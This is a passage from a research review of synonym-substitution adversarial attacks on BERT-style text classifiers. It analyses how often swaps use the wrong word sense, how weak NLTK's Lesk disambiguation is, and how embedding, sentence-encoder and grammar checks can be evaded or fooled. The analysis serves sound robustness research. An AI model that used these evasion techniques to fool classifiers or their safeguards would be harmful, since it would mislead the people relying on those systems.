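| Word embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Of the three sources, WordNet offered by far the most matched synonyms, but still only about one for every five words the attack might replace. The comparison may favor WordNet, because its synsets also determine which synonyms count as matched. A good substitute that WordNet's editors never put in the right synset counts as "other", and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge those words.

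Their printed examples include both good and bad replacements. In a headline about a private team that "Sets Launch Date" for a space flight, BERT generated "announces" as a replacement for "sets". The two verbs aren't synonyms, but the headline still works. When "private" was hidden, BERT generated "google", "ukrainian" and "baltimore". For "on" in "The Race is On", both BERT methods generated "over", which reads naturally but reverses the meaning.

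### Why so many swaps have the wrong sense

PWWS could produce mostly mismatched swaps even if mismatched candidates were no more damaging to the classifier than matched ones. Suppose a word has *m* matched and *n* mismatched candidates, and a candidate's effect on the classifier is independent of its sense. Each candidate is then equally likely to be the most damaging, so the search picks a matched one with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). This probability is one third for "recommend" in a film review, where one of the three candidates is matched, and zero for the animal sense of "dog", which has no single-word synonyms.

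The search also tends to choose words with many candidates. If each candidate lowers the probability of the correct label by a random amount between 0 and 0.4, the best of *c* candidates lowers it by 0.4 × *c*/(*c* + 1) on average, which is 0.20 for a word with one candidate and 0.36 for a word with nine. PWWS therefore tends to replace the word with nine candidates first, and the label may change before it reaches the word with one. The word with nine probably has several senses, and most of its candidates will belong to the wrong ones.

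A wrong-sense word may also do more damage than a right-sense one. "Bailiwick" is an unusual word to find beside "peptides", and a classifier may handle unusual combinations badly. If a word has one matched and three mismatched candidates, and each mismatched candidate is twice as likely as the matched one to be the most damaging, the word gets a matched swap one time in seven, compared with one in four if all the candidates were equally likely.

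Chiang and Lee's figures show little sign of this last effect. Among the WordNet synonyms in the three candidate sets above, 18% to 19% were matched before any search had chosen between them, compared with 17% to 21% of the synonyms that PWWS used. The comparison is rough because the candidates came from different sources and the attacks changed different words. The paper doesn't compare each PWWS replacement with the other candidates for the same word, which would be a direct test.

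### How the program guesses the sense

All of these counts depend on step 1 of the sorting procedure. Chiang and Lee write only that they used NLTK for disambiguation. *Source code for nltk.wsd*, by Tan and Milajevs, shows that NLTK's module for this task has just one function, "lesk". The function is named after Michael Lesk, who proposed in 1986 that a program could choose a word's sense by comparing dictionary definitions.

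Lesk's original method compared the definitions of a word with the definitions of its neighbours. NLTK's function is simpler, although its documentation calls it the original. It counts how many different words in the text also occur in each definition of the target word, and returns the sense with the highest count:

chosen sense = argmax over *j* of |words in the text ∩ words in the definition of σⱼ|

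The function gives "the" as much weight as "money". It doesn't reduce words to their dictionary forms, so "deposit" and "deposits" don't match, and it doesn't remove punctuation from the definitions.

The example in NLTK's *Sample usage for wsd* is "I went to the bank to deposit money." The function chooses the sense of "bank" that means a money box. Counting the shared words by hand shows how close the decision was:

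| Sense of "bank" | Words shared with the sentence |
|---|---|
| a container for keeping money at home | the, money |
| a financial institution | the, money |
| a slope in the turn of a road | the, to |
| land beside water | the |

Three senses tie with two words each, so the answer depends on how the code breaks ties. In a 2019 copy of the code, Tan and Milajevs's *Word Sense Disambiguation Algorithms*, the function compares the tied synsets, apparently by name, and picks the last alphabetically. That is "savings_bank", NLTK's name for the money-box synset. The newer code picks the first of the tied senses in WordNet's order, which is the financial institution. Chiang and Lee's study dates from between the two copies, and they don't say which version they used.

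Their own example shows how much the tie rule can matter. None of WordNet's three definitions of "recommend" shares a word with "I highly recommend it", so all three tie at zero. The newer code would choose the first sense, "push for something", so it would wrongly class "urge" as matched and "commend" as mismatched. The older code would probably choose the third sense, which has no synonyms, and class both as mismatched.

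### How often the guess is right

The closest published test of this method is in *Using Distributional Similarity for Lexical Expansion in Knowledge-based Word Sense Disambiguation*, by Miller, Biemann and colleagues. Like NLTK's, their basic program compares a sentence with WordNet's definitions and keeps common words such as "the", but it ignores capitalization, leaves out the target word and treats tied senses as equally likely. They ran it on Senseval-2 and Senseval-3, two collections of texts in which people had marked the sense of each word.

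Other researchers have tested different versions. Fernández-Amorós, Gonzalo and Verdejo, in *The Role of Conceptual Relations in Word Sense Disambiguation*, tried a simple version on every noun in SemCor, a large collection of sense-tagged texts. Vasilescu and Langlais (2004), in *Désambiguïsation de corpus monolingues par des approches de type Lesk*, used a version that falls back on the most frequent sense when it finds no shared words. Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2017), in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, tested a version that also uses the definitions of related senses and gives rare words more weight.

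| Test | Lesk right | Random choice right | Commonest sense right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, Senseval-2 | 39.0% | 39.5% | 65.4% |
| Miller and colleagues, Senseval-3 | 35.4% | 32.9% | 65.6% |
| Fernández-Amorós and colleagues, SemCor nouns | 27.4% | 28.5% | 70.0% |
| Vasilescu and Langlais, Senseval-2 | 50–58% | not given | 58% |
| Raganato and colleagues, five collections | 48.7% | not given | 65.2% |

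In the first three rows, the method did about as well as choosing a sense at random. In the last two, it beat random choice but did no better than always choosing the most common sense. Verbs are especially difficult. The version that Raganato and colleagues tested chose the right sense for only 27.9% of them.

Miller and colleagues examined why the basic method fails. In "The loan interest is paid monthly", the right definition of "interest" is "a fixed charge for borrowing money", which shares no words with the sentence. On another collection, the basic program found no shared words for 18% of the words it had to disambiguate. They also checked ten of its wrong answers that a better version had corrected, and in all ten the only overlaps were common words such as "the", "of" and "in".

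Based on the first two rows, 61% to 65% is a reasonable estimate of the error rate for NLTK's older code. The newer tie rule should do better because it favours common senses. Its error rate may be closer to the 42% to 50% that Vasilescu and Langlais found, though their program also ignored words like "the".

These tests include words with only one sense, which no program can get wrong. The error rate on ambiguous words must therefore be higher than the overall figures.

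### Correcting the count

It is possible to work out how far a poor disambiguator could have distorted the result. Let *p* be the true share of matched swaps among the synonyms, and let *e* be the share of words for which the program picks the wrong sense. If the program is right equally often for matched and mismatched swaps, it correctly recognises *p*(1 − *e*) of the swaps as matched. The observed share, 0.212, must be at least this large, since the program may also class some mismatched swaps as matched by accident. So:

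*p* ≤ 0.212 / (1 − *e*)

| Error rate *e* | Highest possible matched share, main text | Highest possible matched share, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 42% | 36% |
| 0.58 | 50% | 43% |
| 0.61 | 54% | 47% |
| 0.65 | 61% | 52% |

If the program was right at least half the time, most of the synonyms had the wrong sense. The upper limit on the share with the right sense passes 50% only when the program's error rate is above about 0.58, or 0.64 with the appendix figures for BERT. But the best estimates of the error rate for NLTK's older code are around or above those values, so the count alone can't rule out that slightly more than half of the synonyms had the right sense.

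The true share is probably well below the limit, because the formula ignores swaps that the program classed as matched by accident. Suppose the program wrongly puts a fraction *f* of the mismatched swaps in the matched group whenever it picks the wrong sense. Then, ignoring the few matched swaps that stay matched despite a wrong guess:

0.212 = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*ef*

If a word has six senses, the replacement in a mismatched swap belongs to one of the five wrong ones. If the program's wrong guesses are spread evenly among those five, *f* is one fifth. With *e* at 0.61, the equation gives a true matched share of about 34%, which is higher than Chiang and Lee's figure but still means that about two thirds of the synonyms have the wrong sense.

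A more serious problem arises if the program does no better than chance. Suppose each word has *k* senses, its replacement belongs to one of them, and the program picks a sense at random. It will pick the replacement's sense one time in *k*, whether or not that sense is the right one. With five senses per word, it would count 20% of swaps as matched even if the true figure were 0% or 100%. The 21.2% in the main text is uncomfortably close to this, as are the 18% to 19% in the candidate sets.

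The count may still be meaningful. Chiang and Lee don't report how many senses the swapped words had, and if the average was very different from five, the similarity is a coincidence. Repeating the count with randomly chosen senses would show how much the disambiguator contributed. Having people mark the senses in a few hundred of the original sentences would be an even better test.

The calculation also assumes that *e* is the same for every word, but a word with one sense has an error rate of zero, and its synonyms are always matched. Suppose 10% of the swapped words have one sense and the program gets 65% of the rest wrong. The single-sense words account for 10 points of the observed 21.2%, leaving 11.2 points to correct. The limit is then 10% + 11.2%/0.35, or 42%, instead of the 51% that the basic formula gives for the same average error rate of 58.5%. Errors could also be more common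 among matched swaps, in which case the true matched share could exceed the limits in the table.

The evidence that wrong senses are very common is fairly good, but the figure of 75% is much less certain. The printed examples support the general finding even if the disambiguator is inaccurate, because a reader can see that "lineage" is wrong for a blood test.

### Wrong senses that fit and right senses that don't

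Chiang and Lee are too strict in regarding mismatched swaps as invalid, because WordNet often divides one ordinary meaning into several senses. Raganato and colleagues point out that it lists 22 meanings for the verb "keep", six of which concern possession or its transfer. If an attack replaces "keep" with a synonym from a related sense, the sentence may mean the same as before. The verbs in Raganato and colleagues' test collections averaged 10.4 possible senses, and the nouns averaged 4.8.

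People also disagree about which WordNet sense a word has. Vasilescu and Langlais mention the criticism that WordNet's distinctions are often too fine for human readers to agree on. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give a range of about 70% to 95% for agreement between annotators, depending on the word, the list of senses and other conditions. Fernández-Amorós and colleagues suggest that the people who tagged SemCor tended to choose the first sense that seemed to fit, so later senses might have fitted too. If two careful readers would assign different senses to a word, there is little reason to call the synonyms for one sense valid and those for the other invalid.

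Merging similar senses makes disambiguation look much easier. Miller and colleagues' basic program was 67.9% accurate on a collection that groups WordNet's senses into broader clusters. The accuracy of random choice also rose, to 61.3%, so most of the gain came from having fewer options. *Exploring automatic word sense disambiguation with decision lists and the Web* reports 83% precision with broad sense groups for a selected set of words, compared with 68% for all words with the usual WordNet senses. The two figures cover different words, so not all of the difference comes from the grouping.

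Chiang and Lee didn't repeat their count with broader senses, so it isn't clear how many of the mismatched swaps were harmless. If their figures are otherwise correct, about 37% of the mismatched synonyms would have to fit their sentences for half of all the synonyms to fit. That seems possible for verbs with many overlapping senses, but less likely for swaps such as replacing "study" with "bailiwick".

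Chiang and Lee acknowledge that even a synonym with the right sense may not fit the words around it. "Canis familiaris" is in the correct synset for a pet dog, but it sounds wrong in a sentence about taking the dog for a walk. In "he made up a story to avoid punishment", "taradiddle" is a synonym for "story" in exactly the right sense, but most readers wouldn't know the word. Chiang and Lee therefore treat a WordNet synonym of the right sense as only a minimum requirement for a valid swap.

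## The checks attackers add and what they miss

A wrong-sense candidate does no harm if the attack rejects it. Chiang and Lee found that about three quarters of PWWS's swaps use the wrong sense, but PWWS has no constraint on meaning, so the figure applies only to unfiltered WordNet lookup. Other attacks compare the new word with the old one, compare the two versions of the text, or check grammar and fluency. None of these checks identifies the original word's sense, but some might still remove wrong-sense synonyms indirectly.

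Chiang and Lee list the constraints on meaning and grammar that eight attacks use. In the table, a similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

| Attack | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | none | none | none |
| Genetic attack | 0.75 | none | fluency |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | part of speech |
| BERT-Attack | none | 0.7 or less, depending on the dataset | none |
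| BAE | none | 0.936 | none |
| CLARE | none | 0.7 | none |
| A2T | 0.8 | 0.9 | part of speech |
| TextFooler-Adj | 0.9 | 0.98 | part of speech, grammar |

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) introduced the genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE take their candidates from a language model's predictions. A2T produces examples for adversarial training. Morris and colleagues created TextFooler-Adj, a stricter version of TextFooler.

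Papers express these thresholds in different units. Chiang and Lee give the genetic attack's threshold as a squared distance of 0.5. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so this threshold is a cosine of 0.75. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler with a word threshold of 0.7, but later papers give 0.5. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives TextFooler's sentence threshold as 0.5 instead of 0.878. Both figures could describe the same limit. If a program scores similarity as 1 minus the angle in radians, a score of 0.5 means an angle of 0.5 radians, which has a cosine of 0.878.

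### Part of speech, stop words and word forms

TextFooler labels each word's part of speech with a program called a tagger and keeps only candidates with the same label as the original word. A strict version of this check rejects the noun "bailiwick" as a replacement for the verb "study". Like the part-of-speech filters in WordNet lookups, it still accepts "urge" for "recommend", because both are verbs.

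A part-of-speech check can also miss a synonym that came from the wrong part of speech. In the PWWS headline about a company that "Wins Grant to Study Peptides", the verb "wins" became "profits" and the noun "grant" became "yield". WordNet lists "profits" under the noun "win" and "yield" under the verb "grant". But "profits" can also be a verb and "yield" a noun, so both may pass the check in their new positions. Restricting the WordNet lookup to the original word's part of speech avoids this. According to Chiang and Lee, TextFooler also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which would allow even "bailiwick".

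Stop words are very common words that an attack leaves alone. Jin and colleagues exclude words such as "the", "when" and "none" to protect the grammar. Excluding them doesn't restrict the candidates for any other word, and less common words can also be essential to the meaning. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", so the new sentence can reasonably be read as positive. BERT's label changed from negative with 83.9% confidence to positive with 99.8%.

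Re-inflection changes a replacement's form to match the original, so that "recommends" becomes "urges" rather than "urge". Chiang and Lee mention no such step for any of the eight attacks. Morris and colleagues checked 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler or the genetic attack and found that errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 in the originals to 328, and errors like "a grates" from 20 to 294. Re-inflection would remove many of these mistakes, but it would also make some wrong-sense swaps harder to spot, because a sentence like "The critic urges it" is grammatical.

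### Caps on the number of changes

The genetic attack also limits the percentage of words it may change, according to TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use*, and A2T has a similar limit. TextFooler has no such limit, and against BERT it changed an average of 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews and 22.0% in AG's News stories.

A cap on the number of swaps gives an attack fewer chances to choose a bad synonym, but it doesn't make any one synonym more likely to have the right sense. If each synonym independently had a one-in-three chance of having the right sense, all three synonyms in a text with three swaps would fit only one time in 27.

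### Why one vector cannot separate senses

A word-embedding constraint accepts a replacement *w′* for *w* only if the cosine between their vectors reaches a threshold δ:

cos(v(w), v(w′)) ≥ δ

Each word has one vector, whatever sentence it appears in, so "recommend" and "urge" get the same similarity score in a film review as in advice from a travel agent. A similarity threshold must allow the swap in both or forbid it in both, although only the travel agent's sentence uses the sense that the two words share.

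A very strict threshold can still exclude some wrong-sense synonyms. If "smart" and "sunny" both have a cosine of at least 0.9 with "bright", each is within 25.8 degrees of it, so they are at most 51.7 degrees apart and their cosine with each other is at least 0.62. Words for cleverness and sunshine are unlikely to be that similar, so a threshold of 0.9 would probably exclude at least one of them. With a threshold of 0.5, both could pass even if they were 120 degrees apart. But the strict threshold may exclude the word that fits the sentence and keep the one that doesn't.

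Chiang and Lee tested how well this kind of constraint separates good swaps from bad ones. For each word that TextFooler had changed in AG's News stories, they collected matched synonyms, mismatched synonyms, antonyms and inflected or derived forms. They also drew random frequent and rare words from the dataset's vocabulary. They then measured each candidate's similarity to the original word in the embedding space that TextFooler uses.

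Chiang and Lee measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are matched synonyms, and recall is the share of matched synonyms that are accepted. The curve plots precision against recall as the acceptance threshold changes. A perfect test scores 1, and they give 0.5 as the score for random guessing.

| Matched synonyms compared with | AUPR |
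|---|---|
| mismatched synonyms | 0.627 |
| antonyms | 0.980 |
| inflected or derived forms | 0.433 |
| random frequent words | 0.900 |
| random rare words | 0.919 |

The constraint works well for removing unrelated words and antonyms, which this embedding space is designed to keep apart. It does little to separate matched synonyms from mismatched ones, and it tends to rank "recommends" above any true synonym of "recommend".

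The 0.627 figure may understate how well the constraint works, for two reasons. First, random guessing scores 0.5 only if the two groups are the same size, and the paper doesn't give their sizes. With four mismatched synonyms for every matched one, roughly the ratio among PWWS's swaps, guessing would score 0.2, and 0.627 would be a much better result. Second, Chiang and Lee sorted the synonyms with NLTK's disambiguator, which is often wrong. Its mistakes would mix the two groups and probably make the constraint look worse than it is. Even if the true figure is higher, the underlying problem remains that a pair of words gets the same score in every sentence.

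Comparing word vectors can pick synonyms that fit the intended sense more often than chance, because a word's vector mostly reflects its common uses. If "bright" usually describes light in the training text, its vector will tend to be closer to synonyms for that sense. This helps when a sentence uses "bright" to describe light and hurts when it uses a rarer sense.

### Why sentence similarity barely changes

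A sentence encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) in these attacks, represents a whole passage as one vector. Because the vector depends on all the words, it could reflect that "urge" doesn't fit after "highly". In practice, a swap leaves most of the passage unchanged, so the vector changes little.

A simplified encoder shows the size of the problem. Suppose it adds up one vector for each of *n* words, and all of these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If an attack replaces one word with another whose vector has a cosine of *c* with the original's and is at right angles to the rest, the similarity between the two passages is:

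(n − 1 + c) / n

TextFooler compares a window of 15 words, with seven on each side of the changed word. Replacing that word with an unrelated one (*c* = 0) gives a similarity of 0.933, above the threshold of 0.878. A replacement with a word similarity of 0.5 gives 0.967. Comparing an entire 39-word news item raises the score for the unrelated word to 0.974. Real encoders are more complicated than this, but the unchanged words keep their scores high too.

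Chiang and Lee measured the effect on USE. In each AG's News story, they replaced between one and ten words, in random order, at the positions TextFooler had changed. Each version used only one type of replacement, such as mismatched synonyms or antonyms. They then compared the 15 words around the latest change with the same part of the original.

Even when the replacements were random frequent words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. A score of 0.80 would fail TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 but pass those of BERT-Attack and CLARE. Matched and mismatched synonyms gave almost the same similarity, and antonyms scored only slightly lower. Inflected forms scored highest. The scores for the different types overlapped so much that no single threshold could separate good swaps from bad ones.

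Comparing whole texts made the scores even higher. Two encoders trained on human ratings of sentence similarity were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, but Chiang and Lee found that one still could not reliably tell matched synonyms from mismatched ones. Two stronger general-purpose encoders had much the same problems as USE.

BAE has a further weakness because it compares each version of the text with the previous one instead of the original. A cosine threshold of 0.936 allows an angle of up to 20.6 degrees at each step. Five steps in the same direction could move the text more than 100 degrees from the original, even though each step would pass the check.

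### Attacking the encoder itself

An attack that uses a sentence encoder to check altered text can succeed because either the classifier or the encoder makes a mistake. Morris calls an altered text that fools the encoder a second-order adversarial example. In his main example, the premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the hypothesis changes from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction. But USE gives the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with TextFooler's threshold would count this as the classifier's error.

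To find such cases, Morris replaced words with their WordNet antonyms, which should change the meaning, and searched for versions that the encoder still rated as similar to the original. In the main experiments, at least three words had to change. He also ran an ordinary attack that replaced words with WordNet synonyms to fool the classifier. He tested both attacks, each with a fluency check, on film reviews and natural language inference, using 100 examples and three classifiers per dataset.

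At any threshold, the ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris concludes that most adversarial examples may be real errors by the classifier. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because his ordinary attack takes synonyms from all of a word's senses. If "urge" replaces "recommend" and both the encoder and the fluency check accept it, the example counts as a classifier error, though nobody has checked the sense. The antonym attack also measures only how easily a search can find one kind of bad replacement, not how many bad replacements an ordinary attack uses.

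Morris also compared USE with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using vectors that depend on context. His measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is higher when a constraint allows many successful synonym attacks before it allows many antonym attacks. USE scored between 0.383 and 0.730, and BERTScore between 0.290 and 0.590. USE did better in all nine comparisons, once by only 0.001.

Yet BERTScore was better than USE at distinguishing synonym swaps from antonym swaps when no search was involved. On altered inference hypotheses, its AUC was 0.710, compared with 0.635 for USE and 0.5 for guessing. A constraint can therefore do reasonably well on a fixed set of examples and still fail against a search that looks for its mistakes.

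### Fluency and grammar

A fluency constraint uses a language model to check whether the new wording is likely. The genetic attack measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. Morris used a simpler rule with GPT-2, rejecting a substitution if the new word's log-probability was 2.0 or more below the original's. With natural logarithms, the new word had to be at least about one seventh as likely as the original.

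Unlike word embeddings, this check depends on the sentence. It has a fair chance of rejecting "I highly urge it", because "urge" is an unusual word after "highly". But a likely word can still change the meaning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), whose HQA-VLAttack targets systems that match images with captions, point out that a language model filling the gap in "I … you" may suggest either "love" or "hate". The check can also reject a correct but rare synonym. In a sentence about a made-up story, "taradiddle" might fail while "floor", a synonym for "story" in a building, passes. Chiang and Lee did not test fluency constraints, so it is still unclear how many wrong-sense swaps these constraints remove.

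Grammar checkers are less useful for catching wrong-sense synonyms, because a synonym with the right part of speech and form usually breaks no rule of grammar. The standard checker is LanguageTool, a free program that combines thousands of handwritten rules with statistics about unusual word sequences.

LanguageTool also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG's News texts in which it found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to wrong forms. Past-tense verbs, for example, became "-ing" forms, as in "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal". LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text, so it caught at most about 22% of the changed verbs. News headlines are a hard test because they already leave out words and bend grammar rules, but the texts also contained full sentences.

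### Thresholds set by people

Most attackers chose their thresholds without asking readers whether the resulting texts kept their meaning. But Morris and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers compare original and altered texts and rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues required.

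They then looked for thresholds that would meet this standard:

1. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second would preserve a sentence's meaning "in general". They chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9 from the answers.
2. With that threshold in place, they produced altered texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 texts per threshold, and the average reached "agree" at 0.98.
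3. They required that LanguageTool find no new grammatical errors.

The sentence encoder in this version was a BERT model trained to judge similarity, though Chiang and Lee list it as USE. A threshold of 0.98 may be stricter on one encoder than on another.

Step 1 cannot show whether a synonym has the right sense, because workers saw pairs such as "bright" and "smart" without a sentence and had to guess how people usually use the words. Step 2 is a better test because workers saw both full texts, but they often disagreed. At the chosen threshold, an average of 5.6 out of ten workers picked the most common of the five answers.

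The thresholds greatly reduced the attack's success against BERT. The last three columns show the success rate of TextFooler-Adj when Morris and colleagues removed one of its checks.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TextFooler-Adj | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
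| Film review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI inference | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MultiNLI inference | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

Attack success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. On the three review datasets, the average rating for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Workers also found it harder to tell altered film review sentences from originals. They were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

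The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack still succeeded on more than half the texts in every dataset, even with a minimum sentence similarity of 0.98. This supports Chiang and Lee's finding that checks based on sentence encoders miss many bad swaps. The grammar check changed the success rate by less than two percentage points.

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. This may overstate the models' robustness, because a threshold of 0.9 also excludes many good synonyms. On the film review sentences, TextFooler-Adj queried the classifier an average of 27.1 times. The sentences average about 20 words, and ranking the words takes one query each, which left only about seven for trying replacements. A more thorough genetic search under the same constraints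 raised the attack's success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%. The attack seems to fail mainly because it has so few replacements to try, and a human writer might find many more.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ask whether valid attacks are feasible under such constraints.

The experiment also shows that comparing attacks with different constraints can be misleading. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than the genetic attack, but when both searches used identical constraints, with TextFooler's original thresholds, the genetic search had a success rate of 95.0% on the film review sentences and TextFooler's had 91.1%. The genetic attack had seemed weaker because its checks were stricter.

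### What passes the strict checks

Passing all three checks doesn't mean that a replacement is a synonym. Chiang and Lee sorted the 1,227 words that TextFooler-Adj had changed in successful attacks on a BERT news classifier:

| Type of replacement | Share |
|---|---|
| Inflected or derived form | 43.2% |
| Other | 42.9% |
| Mismatched synonym | 9.6% |
| Matched synonym | 4.3% |

They describe the surviving swaps as often ungrammatical changes of word form. In one headline, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted", and later in the story "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". These swaps pass because forms of the same word have very similar embeddings and LanguageTool doesn't flag the errors. But such changes make up less than half the total, and against the CNN, LSTM and RoBERTa classifiers, the "other" category was slightly larger.

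With the stricter thresholds, 31% of the replacements that WordNet lists as synonyms (53 of 171) had the right sense, compared with 20% for the original TextFooler on the same dataset, but most still had the wrong sense. The 31% figure is rough because the sample is small and the count depends on the unreliable disambiguator.

A classifier can be at fault even when an attack substitutes the wrong form of a word. Morris and colleagues print a review that tells readers to "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". TextFooler-Adj changed "film" to "films", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. The new sentence is grammatical and still advises against seeing the film or films, so the prediction is wrong. But BERT failed to handle a change of number, so the example isn't evidence about how it handles synonyms.

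Training BERT on altered sentences from either TextFooler or the stricter TextFooler-Adj did not make it significantly harder to attack. From 9,595 film review sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 altered versions and TextFooler-Adj produced 825. Training on the TextFooler-Adj set slightly improved BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while training on the TextFooler set lowered it.

### Checks in recent attacks

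Attacks from 2025 and 2026 mostly reuse the same constraints. *Breaking BERT* (2025) takes synonyms from Datamuse, an online word-finding service, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards texts whose USE similarity to the original is too low. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses a sentence-similarity threshold to decide when to stop the attack. *SEP-Attack* (2026) changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and limits the distance between the original and altered texts. All these checks could allow "urge" in place of "recommend".

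HQA-VLAttack changes only one word per caption. Liu and colleagues chose the same kind of word embeddings as TextFooler because a language model might suggest "hate" for "love", and they write that this guarantees "semantic consistency". The embeddings are a sensible way to exclude antonyms, with an AUPR of 0.980, but the figure for wrong-sense synonyms is only 0.627, which is much weaker support for a guarantee.

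*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed thresholds with a combined score. The attack filters synonyms by part of speech, then searches for altered texts that fool the classifier and score well on four weighted measures: few changed words (0.50), USE similarity (0.25), grammar (0.15) and fluency (0.10). A good result on one measure can therefore make up for a poor result on another. A single wrong-sense synonym can do well on all four, since it changes one word, barely affects USE similarity and may be grammatical and common.

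Ten volunteers labelled 50 of the attack's altered texts from each of two datasets. Their labels were correct for 90.6% of IMDB reviews and 70.4% of film review sentences. Both figures were higher than those for the four competing attacks. As in the PWWS study, correct labels don't show that individual replacements have the right sense. Sentiment is also easier to recover from a long review, which could explain part of the gap between the two datasets.

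The same assumptions appear in defences. *S-GBT* (2026) aims to certify that a classifier's label stays the same under every combination of allowed synonym swaps. It defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, within a maximum distance. The certificate therefore covers any wrong-sense words in that set and misses true synonyms outside it. It may also require the classifier to keep a label that a swap has made incorrect.

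*Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) argues that a replacement should suit the whole sentence, not just resemble the original word. Its method, CONCAT, gives a language model the original sentence and a copy with the target word hidden, so the model can use both the word and its context. In a user study, people strongly preferred CONCAT's substitutes. The method addresses fit with the whole sentence, which the usual constraints leave out, but it is designed to rewrite text well. An attack would still search its candidates for the ones most likely to fool a classifier.

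## Choosing the sense before choosing the synonym

None of the usual checks identifies which sense a word has in its sentence. Chiang and Lee suggest that an attack using WordNet should first identify the sense and then take only the synonyms listed for it. Whether this works depends on how often a program picks the right sense, and language models have recently become much better at that.

### How a sense-first attack would work

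A sense-first version of PWWS would change only the way the attack builds its candidate sets:

1. Find the dictionary form and part of speech of the word *w*.
2. Retrieve the matching WordNet synsets σ₁, σ₂, …, σₖ.
3. Give the sentence and the glosses to a disambiguation program, which chooses one synset, σⱼ.
4. Keep the single-word members of σⱼ other than *w*, and inflect them to match *w*.
5. Search among these candidates as before.

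The program should run step 3 on the original text, before the attack makes any swaps. Otherwise, one bad replacement could cause errors on later words.

Choosing the sense first reduces the candidates for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" from "urge", "advocate" and "commend" to just "commend". It leaves none for "barks" when the word describes a dog. An average word would probably keep about one candidate. WordNet supplied between 3.08 and 3.55 candidates per word in the experiments by Zang and colleagues. If between a fifth and a third of those have the right sense, as the count by Chiang and Lee and the corrections to it suggest, 0.6 to 1.2 remain. This estimate is rough because the shares come from swaps in news stories and the candidate numbers from other kinds of text.

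Choosing the sense first would almost certainly lower an attack's success rate. An attack that uses all the senses can produce every text that a sense-first attack can, so a complete search could never do better with the smaller sets of candidates. A greedy search occasionally might, because extra candidates can lead it to a worse series of substitutions. The size of the drop is unknown, since there seems to be no published attack that works this way and no controlled test of the idea. A good test would run the same search with all candidates, with only those of the chosen sense, and with equally small sets drawn at random. The random sets would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer words to try.

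### Tools that come close

Programmers can do step 3 in one line of code with NLTK's Lesk function, although it often does no better than guessing. Other tools don't choose a sense. According to its documentation, TextFlint uses Lesk's method to choose a sense when looking up antonyms, but its antonym and synonym code both ignore the surrounding sentence.

*SemAttack* (2022) counts how often each part of speech occurs among a word's WordNet synonyms and keeps only the synonyms that belong to the most frequent one. This removes some odd candidates, but it keeps the same synonyms whatever sentence the word appears in. If "study" has more noun synonyms than verb synonyms, the filter keeps the nouns even in "a grant to study peptides", where it is a verb.

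Data augmentation, which creates extra training texts by altering existing ones, has the same problem. *EDA* (2019), a set of simple methods, replaces random words with random synonyms and describes no step for choosing a sense. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) used a thesaurus derived from WordNet that ranks synonyms by how close they are to a word's most frequent meaning. With the setting the paper reports, each synonym was half as likely to be chosen as the one ranked above it, so the replacement was usually close to the most frequent meaning. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) lists one method that picks the synonym that best matches the original word's context. That method mostly replaces adjectives and adverbs and rarely touches verbs, which have the most senses.

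### How accurately programs identify senses

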